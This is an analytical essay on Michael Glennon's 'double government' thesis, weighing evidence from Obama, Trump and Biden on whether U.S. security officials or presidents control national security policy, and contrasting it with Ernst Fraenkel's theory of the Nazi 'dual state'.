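Krasner conceded that presidents have more trouble getting people to carry out their decisions. Kennedy ordered the navy to move its blockade of Cuba from 800 miles out to 500, to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time, and the ships apparently did not move promptly. The navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner also conceded that a president who is short of time may have to accept the options officials give him. Glennon could build on both concessions, since he thinks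 officials keep presidents in a state of emergency.

Krasner's argument, like Glennon's, is hard to refute. Whenever an agency gets its way, Krasner can say that the president did not care enough to stop it, much as Glennon can call any presidential victory an exception. To test Krasner's claim, we need a case where we know, regardless of the outcome, that the president cared and paid attention.

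Obama spent months reviewing the war in Afghanistan in 2009. Bob recalls him complaining that the generals offered only the troop increase they preferred and alternatives that officials had "cook[ed]" to look absurd. According to Krasner, an attentive president can force officials to produce real alternatives. The commander in Afghanistan had asked for about 40,000 more troops, but Obama sent 30,000 and set a date to start bringing them home. He got more of what he wanted than Glennon would predict, but less than Krasner would.

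Healy counts the Afghan decision as a win for the officials. He looked at four of Obama's decisions about war and found that the officials got their way on about half. The military and the CIA wanted the Afghan surge and more drone strikes, and they got both. They generally opposed intervening in Libya, and some senior officers seemed reluctant to fight the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but Obama went ahead with both. Healy concludes that the country gets the wars its security officials want "and also some they don't".

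Four cases are too few to give a reliable win rate, and Healy chose them because they were important. Krasner expects presidents to prevail on important decisions, so a win rate of one half supports Glennon's thesis more than it seems to. Libya and the war on the Islamic State both expanded the work of the security agencies. In the four cases, Obama never stopped a use of force that the officials wanted.

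Ashley Deeks's *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* cites Iran, Israel and Cuba, which are better examples of a president leading. On Iran and Cuba, Obama turned toward diplomacy with old enemies. Glennon cannot exclude these subjects from his theory, because he counts diplomats as part of the network. He could say that the officials did not much mind the changes. To settle this, we would need the private advice the agencies gave before each change. If most agencies advised against a change and then carried it out, presidential control is more than nominal.

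Deeks adds that Congress gave the agencies some of their powers by statute. An agency that uses such a power without asking the president is following the law. Glennon's list does not separate these powers from those that officials built up for themselves, although only the second kind is evidence of double government.

### Fear of the voters

Presidents may also keep security programmes because voters would punish them for an attack. Healy favours this explanation, citing the reporter Daniel Klaidman's book *Kill or Capture* on the aftermath of 25 December 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear. The plot failed, but the political damage was so great that Obama realised a successful attack would ruin his presidency. James Jones, his national security adviser, asked who would want to give up a power three weeks before something happened.

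This explanation resembles Glennon's account of officials who fear blame, except that the pressure comes from the public and the president responds to it himself. If it is right, the president would keep the programmes even if his officials were indifferent. The war on the Islamic State fits this explanation, because the public demanded action after the group beheaded Americans on video, and parts of the military were unenthusiastic.

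A president who cannot run again should feel less electoral pressure, while the agencies' influence should be about the same in both terms. Obama's openings to Iran and Cuba both came to fruition in his second term. Drone strikes in Pakistan also became much rarer, although the CIA may simply have had fewer targets left. These changes support the electoral explanation only modestly, because second-term presidents also know their officials better and still worry about their party and their reputation.

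In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law no longer restrains the president much in security matters, but that politics and public opinion do. A president who wants to stay popular and get things done cannot go far beyond what the public will accept. On this view, Bush and Obama adopted similar policies partly because the same public limited them both.

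Posner and Vermeule say that a wealthy, educated population protects democracy, but Glennon thinks the American public knows too little to do this. He adds that the press depends on officials for access, and that *The Washington Post* ran 27 editorials in favour of the Iraq war. He also argues that if politics worked as a restraint, it would have produced stronger laws. This last argument is doubtful, because voters can frighten a president into caution without wanting a statute, and they may not want strict laws if they fear terrorists more than they fear the NSA.

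Policies that follow public opinion against the agencies' wishes would be the clearest evidence for Posner and Vermeule. The end of bulk phone-records collection in 2015 is a possible example because public opinion turned against the programme before Congress acted, but by then the intelligence director had accepted the change.

### Accumulated wisdom or habit?

Ben Rhodes, one of Obama's deputy national security advisers, coined the name "the Blob" for Washington's foreign policy experts. The Cato Institute's *Build a Better Blob* explains that he meant the hawkish elites he blamed for undermining Obama's plans. The group is wider than Glennon's network because it includes people at universities and think tanks who may never hold office.

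In 2020 Hal Brands, Peter Feaver and William Inboden, three academics who had worked in government, defended the foreign policy establishment as a "storehouse of accumulated professional wisdom". Their essay, extracted in RealClearWorld as *You're Going to Miss the Blob Once It's Gone*, argues that the establishment is more open and accountable than its critics allow, and that its many quiet successes outweigh its famous failures. A BloombergQuint column, *Intellectuals Who Hate the ‘Blob’ Have a Lot in Common With Trump*, similarly argues that the establishment protects the country from violent swings in policy after each election. On this view, the United States particularly needs continuity because it relies so heavily on non-career officials.

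Patrick Porter, a British professor of international security, agrees that the establishment produces continuity but attributes it to habit. In *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018), he examined several attempts to change American grand strategy, the way a country uses its resources for long-term security. He found that the establishment prevailed on the fundamentals every time. Its members assume that the United States must remain the world's dominant power, and this assumption affects who seems qualified for office. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, the policy is costly and overstretches the country, but policymakers in Washington are reluctant to change it.

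Such habits can persist without pressure from officials because presidents may share them. The political scientist Christopher Fettweis (2023) describes beliefs as ideas that people have absorbed and accept as true, often without further analysis. Bob thinks the problem may lie outside government, in a "paranoid style" of politics or in American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States has a special role in the world. If so, moving power from officials to elected leaders would change little, because officials, elected leaders and many voters hold the same beliefs.

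Failures should help show whether policy continuity comes from expertise or habit. People with real expertise change their advice when it turns out badly, and a profession that rewards good judgement promotes those who were right. Someone could test this by comparing the later careers of officials and analysts who supported the Iraq war with those of colleagues who opposed it. If supporters did just as well, that would greatly weaken the claim that the establishment is open and accountable.

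Glennon and Porter also disagree about the effects of a crisis. For Glennon, emergencies are the main source of officials' power. In War on the Rocks' *Crisis and Conviction*, Porter says that grand strategy can change when a major shock discredits the old ideas and a determined president is willing to accept the consequences, and he treats Donald Trump's first term as a test of this. His earlier example is Britain, which gave up its empire after the Second World War drained its finances and the Suez crisis of 1956 showed how easily the United States could coerce it. Both men may be right about different kinds of crisis, since a terrorist attack makes people turn to the security agencies, while a lost war or a financial collapse may make them doubt the people in charge.

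The political scientist Robert Jervis objected to claims about the Blob similar to Porter's, in an article that several scholars discussed in *Forum 26 (2021) on Robert Jervis* (Saunders, Cohen and colleagues, 2021). Jervis thought that the United States might simply have behaved as great powers usually do. Showing that an establishment caused the policy would require comparisons with a similar country that lacked one, and no other country is similar enough. Raphael Cohen, of the RAND Corporation, went further and said that the Blob does not exist, citing the fights between Colin Powell and Dick Cheney over invading Iraq and between Gates and Hillary Clinton over Libya. He suggested that when officials seem to resist a president, the cause may be the friction of a huge organisation, or the president's idea may be a bad one.

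Cohen's examples show that senior officials disagree about particular wars. They do not show that any of these officials doubted that the United States should be the dominant power in the Middle East, and this is the kind of agreement Porter has in mind. Friction would be easy to recognise, because if it alone explained policy continuity, it would slow the orders officials like about as much as those they dislike.

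### Is security different from trade or climate?

Glennon anticipates the objection that all of this is true of any technical field. Members of Congress cannot check the economics behind a trade agreement or the computer models behind climate policy. In the 2008 financial crisis, experts told hastily assembled legislators that the financial system would collapse without massive, immediate help. He agrees that elected leaders make hollow choices in these fields too.

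He answers that security agencies have "the power of irreversibility". They can kill, jail and spy on people, frighten critics into silence and hide what they have done. People can still campaign against a bad tariff, but a security service can damage the institutions that would correct its mistakes.

This answer leaves much of the critics' case intact. If security officials gain influence in the same way as trade economists, expertise is a large part of the explanation, and security differs in the harm that can follow. But climate policy can also lead to harm that nobody can quickly undo. Glennon's stronger point is that security agencies can use their powers against the people who oversee them. The NSA's tapping of Senator Church's overseas calls is evidence that this has happened. The Obama administration's seizure of two months of phone records from Associated Press journalists is less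 direct evidence.

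## What happens when a president tries to overrule the security agencies?

A president can overrule the security agencies if he checks that they have obeyed and accepts the political consequences. In his first term, Donald Trump twice ordered American troops out of Syria. Officials persuaded him each time to leave some behind, and then hid how many had stayed. Joe Biden left Afghanistan against the advice of his senior generals. In his second term, Trump removed dozens of senior officials and fought a war with Iran that several commanders said was weakening American forces elsewhere. These conflicts are a better test of the double government thesis than the continuity between Bush and Obama, because the president and his officials clearly wanted different things.

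### Obama and the generals

When Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan in 2009, he wanted his options to include a smaller war. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, offered him 85,000 more troops, 40,000, or about 10,000. The army could hardly spare 85,000, and 10,000 would have done little except train Afghan forces, so only the middle option looked serious. Bob Woodward recounts in *Obama's Wars* (2010) that James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked on a plan for 20,000 troops, which Vice President Biden liked. Mike Mullen, the chairman, tried to keep it from reaching the White House. If the agenda-setter model is right, he had good reason to, since whoever writes the proposals loses much of his power once the president has another option.

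Publicity made it harder for Obama to refuse his generals more troops. In September 2009 McChrystal's confidential report was leaked to *The Washington Post*, and Americans read that the mission might fail without reinforcements. Obama then sent 30,000 more troops, but announced that they would begin to come home in July 2011, and he kept to that date. David Petraeus, by then the commander, told senators that the president's timetable was more aggressive than the one he had recommended. The generals got most of the troops they wanted, but for less time than they had sought.

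Obama fired General McChrystal after a magazine quoted the general and his staff mocking civilian leaders. The firing did Obama little political harm, partly because he replaced McChrystal with Petraeus, who was more famous. Obama told the public that this was "a change in personnel" and that the policy would stay the same. A president can therefore win a dispute with a general without changing what the armed forces are doing.

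### Syria in 2018 and 2019

Trump declared Islamic State defeated in December 2018 and ordered the roughly 2,000 American troops in Syria to leave. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and Brett McGurk, the envoy to the coalition fighting the group, resigned. Glennon had predicted that officials would resign and join the outcry if a president reversed a major policy. Trump then agreed to keep a small force there. He repeated the order in October 2019 and backed down again, agreeing to leave several hundred troops to "secure" oil fields held by America's Kurdish allies.

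James Jeffrey, who ran Syria policy at the State Department and took over McGurk's job, described officials' resistance to withdrawal in an interview soon after the 2020 election. Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump's Mideast Record* (2020) quotes him as saying that each time Trump was inclined to pull out, officials came up with "five better arguments for why we needed to stay", and that his team was "always playing shell games" to keep its leaders from learning how many troops were there. Trump had first agreed to about 200 troops, and reports at the time gave the official figure as 200 to 400. Jeffrey said the real number was "a lot more than" 200, and anonymous officials put it at about 900.

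In that interview, Jeffrey described both giving the president better arguments and hiding the number of troops from him. Giving better arguments is an adviser's job, and a president who changes his mind after hearing them has used his authority. Hiding the number of troops takes that authority away, because a president who agrees to 200 troops and gets 900 cannot tell whether anyone has carried out his decision.

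The admission leaves some doubt about who was deceived, because Jeffrey spoke of "our leadership" and did not name Trump. The number of troops was classified, and apparently even members of the administration who wanted to end the war did not know it. Trump may not have known it either, or he may have cared more about announcing a withdrawal than completing one. The Nation called the deception an attack on democracy but gave Trump much of the blame, arguing that he never fought for his own goal, while Nixon and Obama achieved breakthroughs by outwitting the security establishment. Krasner would agree that an inattentive president gets what officials give him. Still, Trump gave the order twice, and officials' lies as well as his own inattention defeated it.

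Jeffrey doesn't fit the picture of a disloyal official either. He stood by a 2016 open letter he had signed calling Trump erratic, but he thought Trump's Middle East policy was better than Bush's or Obama's and advised Biden to continue it. He seems to have believed that keeping troops in Syria served Trump's wider aim of containing Iran and Russia. Officials can mislead a president without feeling disloyal if they are sure they understand his interests better than he does.

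Biden did not order the troops out, but the public troop counts were unreliable under him too. The Pentagon said for years that it had about 900 troops in Syria, then admitted in December 2024 that it had about 2,000. Officials therefore had reasons beyond dislike of Trump to understate the number. Glennon's argument about incentives explains this better than the popular idea of a deep state plotting against one president.

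### Leaving Afghanistan

Trump met similar resistance over Afghanistan. In February 2020 his administration signed an agreement with the Taliban that promised to remove all American troops by May 2021. After losing the November election, he signed an order to bring them home by 15 January, before he left office. A few loyal aides had prepared it without the usual review. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and other senior officials went to the White House to question the order, and Trump dropped it in favour of a cut to 2,500 troops. Skipping the review had stopped the agencies from controlling his options, but only until they learned of the order.

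Biden had opposed the 2009 surge in Afghanistan and came to office convinced that the military had pushed Obama into it. In April 2021 he announced that all troops would leave by September. Milley and General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, later told the Senate that they had recommended keeping 2,500 there. Biden said in a television interview that August that he could not recall anyone telling him that. The withdrawal went ahead against their advice, and the last troops left on 30 August.

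Biden's 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan is the clearest case in two decades of a president ending a war that his generals wanted to continue. Nobody hid troops from him or persuaded him to leave a residual force. The withdrawal also illustrates the political damage that Glennon says deters presidents from overruling the security agencies. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, a suicide bomber killed thirteen American service members during the evacuation, and Biden's approval rating fell below 50 percent and stayed there, although inflation and the pandemic also hurt him.

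Overruling the agencies was easier for Biden than for Trump for two reasons. The agreement with the Taliban had changed the fallback, since keeping troops past the deadline would probably have led to renewed attacks on them. Biden also had a lifetime of experience in foreign policy and had thought about this question for more than ten years. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, he was one of the few presidents informed enough to know which option he preferred without relying on officials.

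Biden ended the twenty-year war in Afghanistan but kept the drone programme that Obama had expanded and that officials had recommended to him as an alternative. He promised to strike terrorists in Afghanistan from outside the country, and in July 2022 a CIA drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul.

### Trump's second term: removing the people

Shortly before Trump first took office, a Lawfare essay doubted that he could carry out his more extreme promises, quoting Truman's remark that Eisenhower would give orders and nothing would happen. Trump's experience with Syria supported this, even though his orders there were lawful. When he returned to office in January 2025, he changed his approach and began by replacing the people who would receive his orders.

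On the night of 24 January 2025, Trump fired about seventeen inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State Departments. The law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and a detailed reason for each firing, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and fire them again. That January he also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had called the phone-records programme unlawful. The board was left with one member and could no longer issue reports.

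In February 2025 Trump turned to the armed forces. Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) lists the departures since Pete Hegseth became Secretary of Defense. The table shows some of the most important departures, along with the firing of Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, described in Cook's *Hegseth fires top military planner* (2026).

| Official | Post | Left | Reported circumstances |
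|---|---|---|---|
| General CQ Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | Trump fired him about 16 months into a four-year term. Hegseth had earlier suggested firing him for promoting diversity policies |
| Admiral Lisa Franchetti | Head of the navy | February 2025 | Hegseth fired her, having once reportedly called her a "DEI hire" |
| General Timothy Haugh | Director of the NSA | April 2025 | No official reason. The far-right activist Laura Loomer had just pressed Trump to fire him |
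| Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse | Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | His agency's assessment of American strikes on Iran had angered Trump |
| Admiral Alvin Holsey | Commander for Latin America | Announced in October 2025 | He retired about a year into a three-year posting, during strikes on boats near Venezuela |
| General Randy George | Head of the army | April 2026 | Hegseth reportedly told him to step down, a few weeks into the war with Iran |
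| Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia | Chief planner for the Joint Chiefs | October 2026 | Officials gave different reasons, including leaks and a lack of confidence |

By September 2026, only the heads of the Marine Corps and the Space Force remained from the Joint Chiefs that Hegseth inherited, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). *The New York Times* reported that he had personally removed at least 45 officers from promotion lists that year, an unusual step because the system normally keeps politicians out of promotions. At the end of September, CBS News reported in *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* (2026) that he said the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals, by firing officers or cutting their positions. When Hegseth fired George, he told critics that the president was simply choosing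 the leaders he wanted, according to Agence France-Presse's *Hegseth fires top US army general in new shake-up* (2026).

In May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, put more than 100 members of the National Security Council staff on leave. The council's professional staff belong to Glennon's Trumanite network and prepare the options that reach the president. The cut removed officials who could slow a decision down, but who might also have given Trump alternatives to whatever the Pentagon or the CIA proposed.

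The intelligence agencies lost senior people too. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, shortly after the council contradicted Trump about Venezuela. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, her temporary successor, began firing staff at the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026).

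A president who has removed dozens of the most senior officers and more than 100 National Security Council staff in under two years has probably replaced a large part of Glennon's network, though the exact share is unknown.

### New rules for career officials

Trump also changed the rules for lower-ranking civilians. A February 2026 regulation created a category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career jobs that influence policy. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) quotes its justification, that "policy resistance is a significant problem". People in the category lose many legal protections, including the right to appeal a dismissal to an independent body. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026), the government estimated that the rule could affect 50,000 people, about 2%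 of the federal workforce, whereas the president normally fills only about 4,000 posts.

The first Schedule Policy/Career order, on 3 June 2026, covered about 8,000 people. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 job descriptions in the order's appendix and found that the Defense Department had the most. Most were for managers, and many concerned buying, hiring and budgets, not policy. Bednar thinks the administration kept the list short because unions and other groups were challenging the rule in court, and expects it to grow if the government wins. Even at 8,000, the order triples the number of civilians a president can dismiss at will.

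The Supreme Court expanded the president's power to fire officials that month. On 29 June it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the ruling leaves open how far this power extends below the heads of agencies, and that it may also raise doubts about job protections for the civil service.

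Most of the security officials Trump removed had no such protection. Presidents could always relieve generals of command, as Truman did with Douglas MacArthur in 1951, and the National Security Act of 1947 let the director of the CIA dismiss any employee when he thought it in the country's interest. *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore matters far more to regulators than to intelligence officers and soldiers. The main exception is watchdogs, such as inspectors general and the privacy board, whose usefulness depends on the president being unable to fire them for what they find.

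### Venezuela and Iran

Trump used force in ways that at least some of his officials had advised or supplied evidence against. In 2025, to justify deporting Venezuelans without hearings, he claimed that Venezuela's government directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council concluded that it probably did not, and Gabbard then dismissed the council's leaders. In September 2025 American forces began sinking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, and Holsey, who oversaw the campaign, announced his retirement the next month, reportedly after raising concerns about it. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

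The intelligence agencies described a smaller threat from Iran than Trump did. Gabbard told Congress in March 2025 that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. When asked about this in June, Trump said, "I don't care what she said." A few days later he bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. When the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the bombing had set the programme back by only a few months, Trump insisted that it had destroyed the sites, and Hegseth fired the agency's director in August.

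Glennon expects officials, not presidents, to exaggerate dangers. On Iran, the agencies gave the cautious estimate, and the president ignored it.

The full war began at the end of February 2026. Six months later, according to Axios, the navy's top officer and the commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America had formally objected to extending deployments for it. They warned that long deployments were reducing their ability to meet threats elsewhere. Barely a quarter of the navy's destroyers were ready to deploy, and the war had used 65% of the country's Patriot interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any shortages and called such objections "standard".

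The objections may reflect rivalry within the armed forces as much as expert judgement, because they came from officers who stood to lose ships and missiles to another region. They also concerned how long to keep fighting, so they do not prove that the officers opposed starting the war. Still, the officers objected through an official channel, and the war continued until both sides had more or less stopped fighting. By late October, Cook reports, the administration was considering whether to resume operations, and Trump had promised to "finish the job". Hegseth fired his chief planner the same week.

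### Were the agencies ever in control?

One view is that the security agencies never controlled policy, since Trump could replace generals and intelligence officials within months using powers that every president had. On this view, earlier presidents kept theirs because they agreed with them or because a fight was not worth the trouble. Glennon can accept nearly all of this, since he thought presidents were held back by fear of the consequences, not a lack of legal power. The second Trump administration shows that he overestimated those consequences, at least for a president like Trump.

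Trump faced less political risk than his predecessors because his supporters already regarded the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as enemies, so firing officials helped him with the voters he needed. A Democrat who fired the head of the army in wartime would have been accused of weakness, and Clinton retreated in 1993 after far milder opposition from the military. Republicans held both houses of Congress and did not stop Trump. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but voters had many complaints, and nobody has isolated the effect of the dismissals.

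Glennon's theory can explain why defying the agencies became less politically risky. This Is Hell, a radio programme that interviewed him in 2017, summarised his view that the CIA, the FBI and the NSA rely on the appearance of democratic control for their legitimacy. Once a president tells his voters that the agencies are working against him, they lose some of the prestige that made them risky to defy. Open conflict did not end their influence immediately. Officials kept troops in Syria during a first term full of public quarrels, but the conflict made the later purge possible.

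The results also differed according to whether the president wanted more or less military action. Obama in 2009 and Trump in Syria wanted less than their officials did, and got only part of what they asked for. Biden got a full withdrawal, but with severe consequences. Presidents who wanted more force than some officials did, as Obama did in Libya and Trump in Venezuela and Iran, got it quickly, because a bombing raid takes hours and needs a few hundred people. A withdrawal takes months and needs the cooperation of the whole army, and the officials who opposed it can point to every later attack as proof that they were right.

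Six or seven cases cannot establish a rule, and these leave out disputes that never reached the newspapers. But they suggest a narrower claim than Glennon's: the agencies are better at preventing a president from reducing the use of force than from increasing it. Evidence against this claim would be a president quickly ending a major military commitment over his officials' objections, with little political damage. Biden quickly withdrew from Afghanistan over such objections, but the withdrawal hurt him politically.

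We don't yet know whether replacing officials will change policy for longer than one presidency. If Glennon is right about incentives, the new generals and directors should soon start protecting their programmes as the old ones did. Gabbard's switch to supporting Section 702 fits this, and the purge has not made the Pentagon smaller, since Trump asked Congress for a record $1.5 trillion defence budget. This is weak evidence because Trump himself wanted both. A better test will come when a later president, perhaps a Democrat, gives an order that Hegseth's appointees dislike.

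The purge may also give the president more obedience but less information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a loyal newcomer who knows little can be less useful to the boss than an independent expert, and Kruse's dismissal gave everyone else in his agency a reason not to report bad news. Officials who tell a president only what he wants to hear have not taken control from him, but they leave him with little control over what happens.

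### Is resistance by officials a safeguard or a usurpation?

Trump's first term started an argument about whether officials should ever resist an elected president. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) described security officials facing "agonizing choices" between resigning, refusing orders and leaking, and asked how later presidents would repair the damage. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, found that lawyers and scholars were split between those who saw a powerful, unaccountable "deep state" and those who saw what she called "benevolent constraints", in which officials restrain a president when Congress and the courts have failed to.

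Ingber, a law professor who places herself loosely in the second camp, thinks both sides exaggerate. She defines resistance broadly, as any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders the branch, including the ordinary friction of a large organisation. She argues that people who fear a deep state overlook the legal authority officials often have for what they do. Congress assigns some decisions directly to officials, courts enforce some of the limits this places on the president, and past presidents set up procedures that bind their successors until someone changes them. She also thinks admirers of resistance overestimate what officials can do alone, since superiors, rival agencies and outsiders constrain them.

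She distinguishes several reasons an official might resist: to enforce the law, to prevent abuse, to defend professional standards of evidence, or because he dislikes the policy. These reasons help sort the recent cases. The inspectors general had a legal duty to report wrongdoing. Kruse's agency was defending its reading of the evidence, and the commanders who objected to the Iran deployments were using a procedure meant for objections. Jeffrey's case is the hardest to defend, because he pursued the policy he preferred by hiding facts from the people entitled to decide.

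Officials who resist a president can have mixed motives, and even well-intentioned resistance can be troubling, as one of Ingber's cases shows. In August 1974, when Nixon was about to resign, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Many people have since praised him, but he was an appointee with no legal right to come between the president and the armed forces. If he had been wrong about Nixon's state of mind, the same act would look like insubordination.

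Goldsmith reached a similarly divided view in "Paradoxes of the Deep State", his chapter in Cass Sunstein's 2018 collection *Can It Happen Here?*, and explained the argument in the Washington Examiner's *Leaks, Trump, Norm-Breaking, and False Choices*. In early 2017 officials leaked details of calls the NSA had intercepted between the Russian ambassador and Michael Flynn, Trump's incoming national security adviser. Flynn, who had lied about the calls, resigned. Goldsmith did not deny that the public learned something important. But he pointed out that the leakers had broken rules against publishing intercepted conversations, exposing Americans caught up in surveillance, and using intelligence for political ends, as J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had done before the reforms of the 1970s.

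Goldsmith would not say whether the leaks were justified, because the facts about Trump and Russia were unsettled and the government was already investigating with full access to the same information. He worried more about the future. He expected later presidents to avoid Trump's breaches of custom, which had hurt Trump, but thought the officials' breaches would last longer because leaking had worked. The first prediction has not held up so far. Trump himself was the next president to break the customs, and he broke them more thoroughly after losing one election and winning another. The second prediction is harder to check, since the Pentagon now treats suspected leaks as grounds for dismissal. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* (2026) reports that Sylvia was dismissed on this basis.

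The political scientists Stephen Skowronek, John Dearborn and Desmond King offer a different explanation in *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic* (2021), arguing that the deep state and the "unitary executive", the theory that all executive power belongs to the president personally, reinforce each other. If every official exists only to carry out the president's will, ordinary expertise, legal advice and delay look like sabotage, and each sign of sabotage becomes a reason to demand more control. The February 2026 regulation follows this reasoning by citing resistance as the ground for removing job protections, and the Supreme Court's majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* adopted much of the unitary executive theory.

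Their argument weakens the popular idea of a deep state more than it weakens Glennon's thesis. In Glennon's account, officials rarely need to sabotage anybody, so his thesis does not depend on treating delay as treason. But the three authors think that officials with some independence are valuable to a republic, and Glennon is much less sure.

Dickinson (2025), in *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President*, wanted to write the security agencies' independence into law. She proposed limiting the president's emergency powers and his power to use troops at home and pardon war crimes, making courts more sceptical of state secrecy claims, and protecting inspectors general from political firing. Her article appeared on 12 January 2025. Twelve days later, Trump fired inspectors general in defiance of protections that Congress had strengthened in 2022. Dickinson had conceded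 that a determined president could tear down any guardrail, but argued that each one makes this harder and encourages officials to resist. The 2022 protections did not delay the firings, but a court ruled that Trump had broken the law.

Glennon warned early against depending on officials to stop a president like Trump. His essay "Security Breach" appeared in *Harper's* in June 2017, when many liberals had begun to look to the FBI and the CIA for protection. RealClearPolicy's *Trump's Tussle With the Bureaucratic State* (2017) includes the essay's opening. In it, Glennon, then a young Senate lawyer working late on a bill, opens the wrong door and finds a State Department lawyer typing text that House staffers then presented as their own. He thought officials who could write the law unnoticed would make poor guardians of democracy. The afterword to the paperback edition of his book rejects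 the idea that the security bureaucracy can or should block an authoritarian populist.

Glennon argues that officials should not block an elected president, because if they succeed they will have shown that they can do the same to a better one. He also argues that they cannot be relied on to do it, since they will go along with whoever controls their careers. The events of 2025 and 2026 support the second claim. Most officials stayed and carried out their orders, and those who objected did so on paper or left. The first claim is a judgement about democracy that events cannot settle, though the Syria case illustrates what Glennon feared. Many people in Washington thought the withdrawal was reckless and were pleased that officials had prevented it, without asking what else those officials might choose to prevent.

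Ingber had expected something close to what happened. She argued that Congress and the courts both give officials their power to resist and limit it, so officials could not take over the role of Congress and the courts if those institutions failed. From January 2027 the Democrats will control both houses and can call dismissed officers to testify, demand the commanders' written objections and refuse to confirm replacements. If she is right, officials who now keep quiet should begin to object more openly once committees are prepared to protect them.

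## How does Ernst Fraenkel's dual state differ from double government?

In a dual state, political leaders can step outside the law whenever they choose, while ordinary courts go on deciding ordinary cases. In a double government, officials escape the control of elected leaders, though they may still obey the law. Some later writers have conflated the two ideas. The distinction helps in judging Trump's second term, because firing officials who resist the president weakens a double government but can help to build a dual state.

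### A labour lawyer in Hitler's Berlin

Ernst Fraenkel was a Jewish lawyer and Social Democrat who defended trade unionists. When the Nazis began forcing Jews out of the legal profession in 1933, they let him stay because he had served in the First World War. He practised in Berlin until 1938 and wrote in secret about the legal system he worked in. An official at the French embassy carried the first draft to Paris in his diplomatic luggage, and Fraenkel fled on 20 September 1938. He revised the book in the United States and published it in English in 1941.

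*The Dual State* (Fraenkel, 1941) relies mostly on court rulings printed in German law journals. The Gestapo, the secret police, would have noticed wider research, and writing about Fraenkel's own cases might have endangered his clients. The journals were surprisingly useful because they kept printing rulings that loyal Nazis disliked.

Fraenkel got the theory from one of his own cases. Douglas Morris, a defence lawyer who has written a book about Fraenkel, describes it in JUSTICE (2021). In 1933 the Nazis took over the German Freethinkers Alliance, a left-wing workers' association, got rid of its politics and kept its profitable cremation business. Fraenkel represented employees the association had dismissed, who claimed severance pay under a 1932 collective agreement. The Supreme Labour Court heard the case in July 1936.

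A Gestapo lawyer told the judges that the regime had destroyed the old association and created a new one, which owed the employees nothing. He said the Gestapo could do, with legal effect, whatever it thought necessary. Fraenkel asked whether it could even dissolve a marriage. "Without doubt!" the lawyer replied. The judges ruled for the employees the same day, reasoning that the Gestapo could change the association's politics without cancelling its debts. The Gestapo then seized the association's assets, including the money it owed the employees.

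Fraenkel concluded that Germany had two systems of government working side by side, which he called the normative state and the prerogative state. The normative state consisted of the official bodies with "elaborate powers for safeguarding the legal order", meaning statutes, court decisions and the acts of administrative agencies. The prerogative state exercised "unlimited arbitrariness and violence unchecked by any legal guarantees". The labour court belonged to the normative state and the Gestapo to the prerogative state, and when they disagreed, the Gestapo won.

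Fraenkel thought that officials of either the civil service or the Nazi party could act in both capacities, so the division does not run between those two institutions. In one case, a Berlin labour court had to rule on an unpublished order signed by Hitler. The court considered his signature sufficient, so it did not ask whether he had signed as head of the party or head of the government.

### How the regime took cases away from the courts

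On 27 February 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament building, burned. The next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties "until further notice". The purpose stated in its preamble was defence against Communist violence. Fraenkel called this decree the constitutional charter of the Third Reich. Emergency powers normally suspend the law for a while in order to restore it. The Nazis kept theirs in force permanently, and German judges had no tradition of asking whether an emergency was real. Fraenkel contrasts them with English judges, who claimed the right to decide whether a state of war existed.

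Some judges resisted at first. A special court in Darmstadt acquitted a group of Jehovah's Witnesses because the constitution protected freedom of worship even in an emergency. Other courts interpreted the decree so broadly that it covered almost anyone. In December 1935 Prussia's highest ordinary court applied it to young Catholics who had gone hiking and played sports together, despite their hostility to "Atheistic Communism." The court reasoned that displaying religious differences divided the nation, and that a divided nation helped the Communists.

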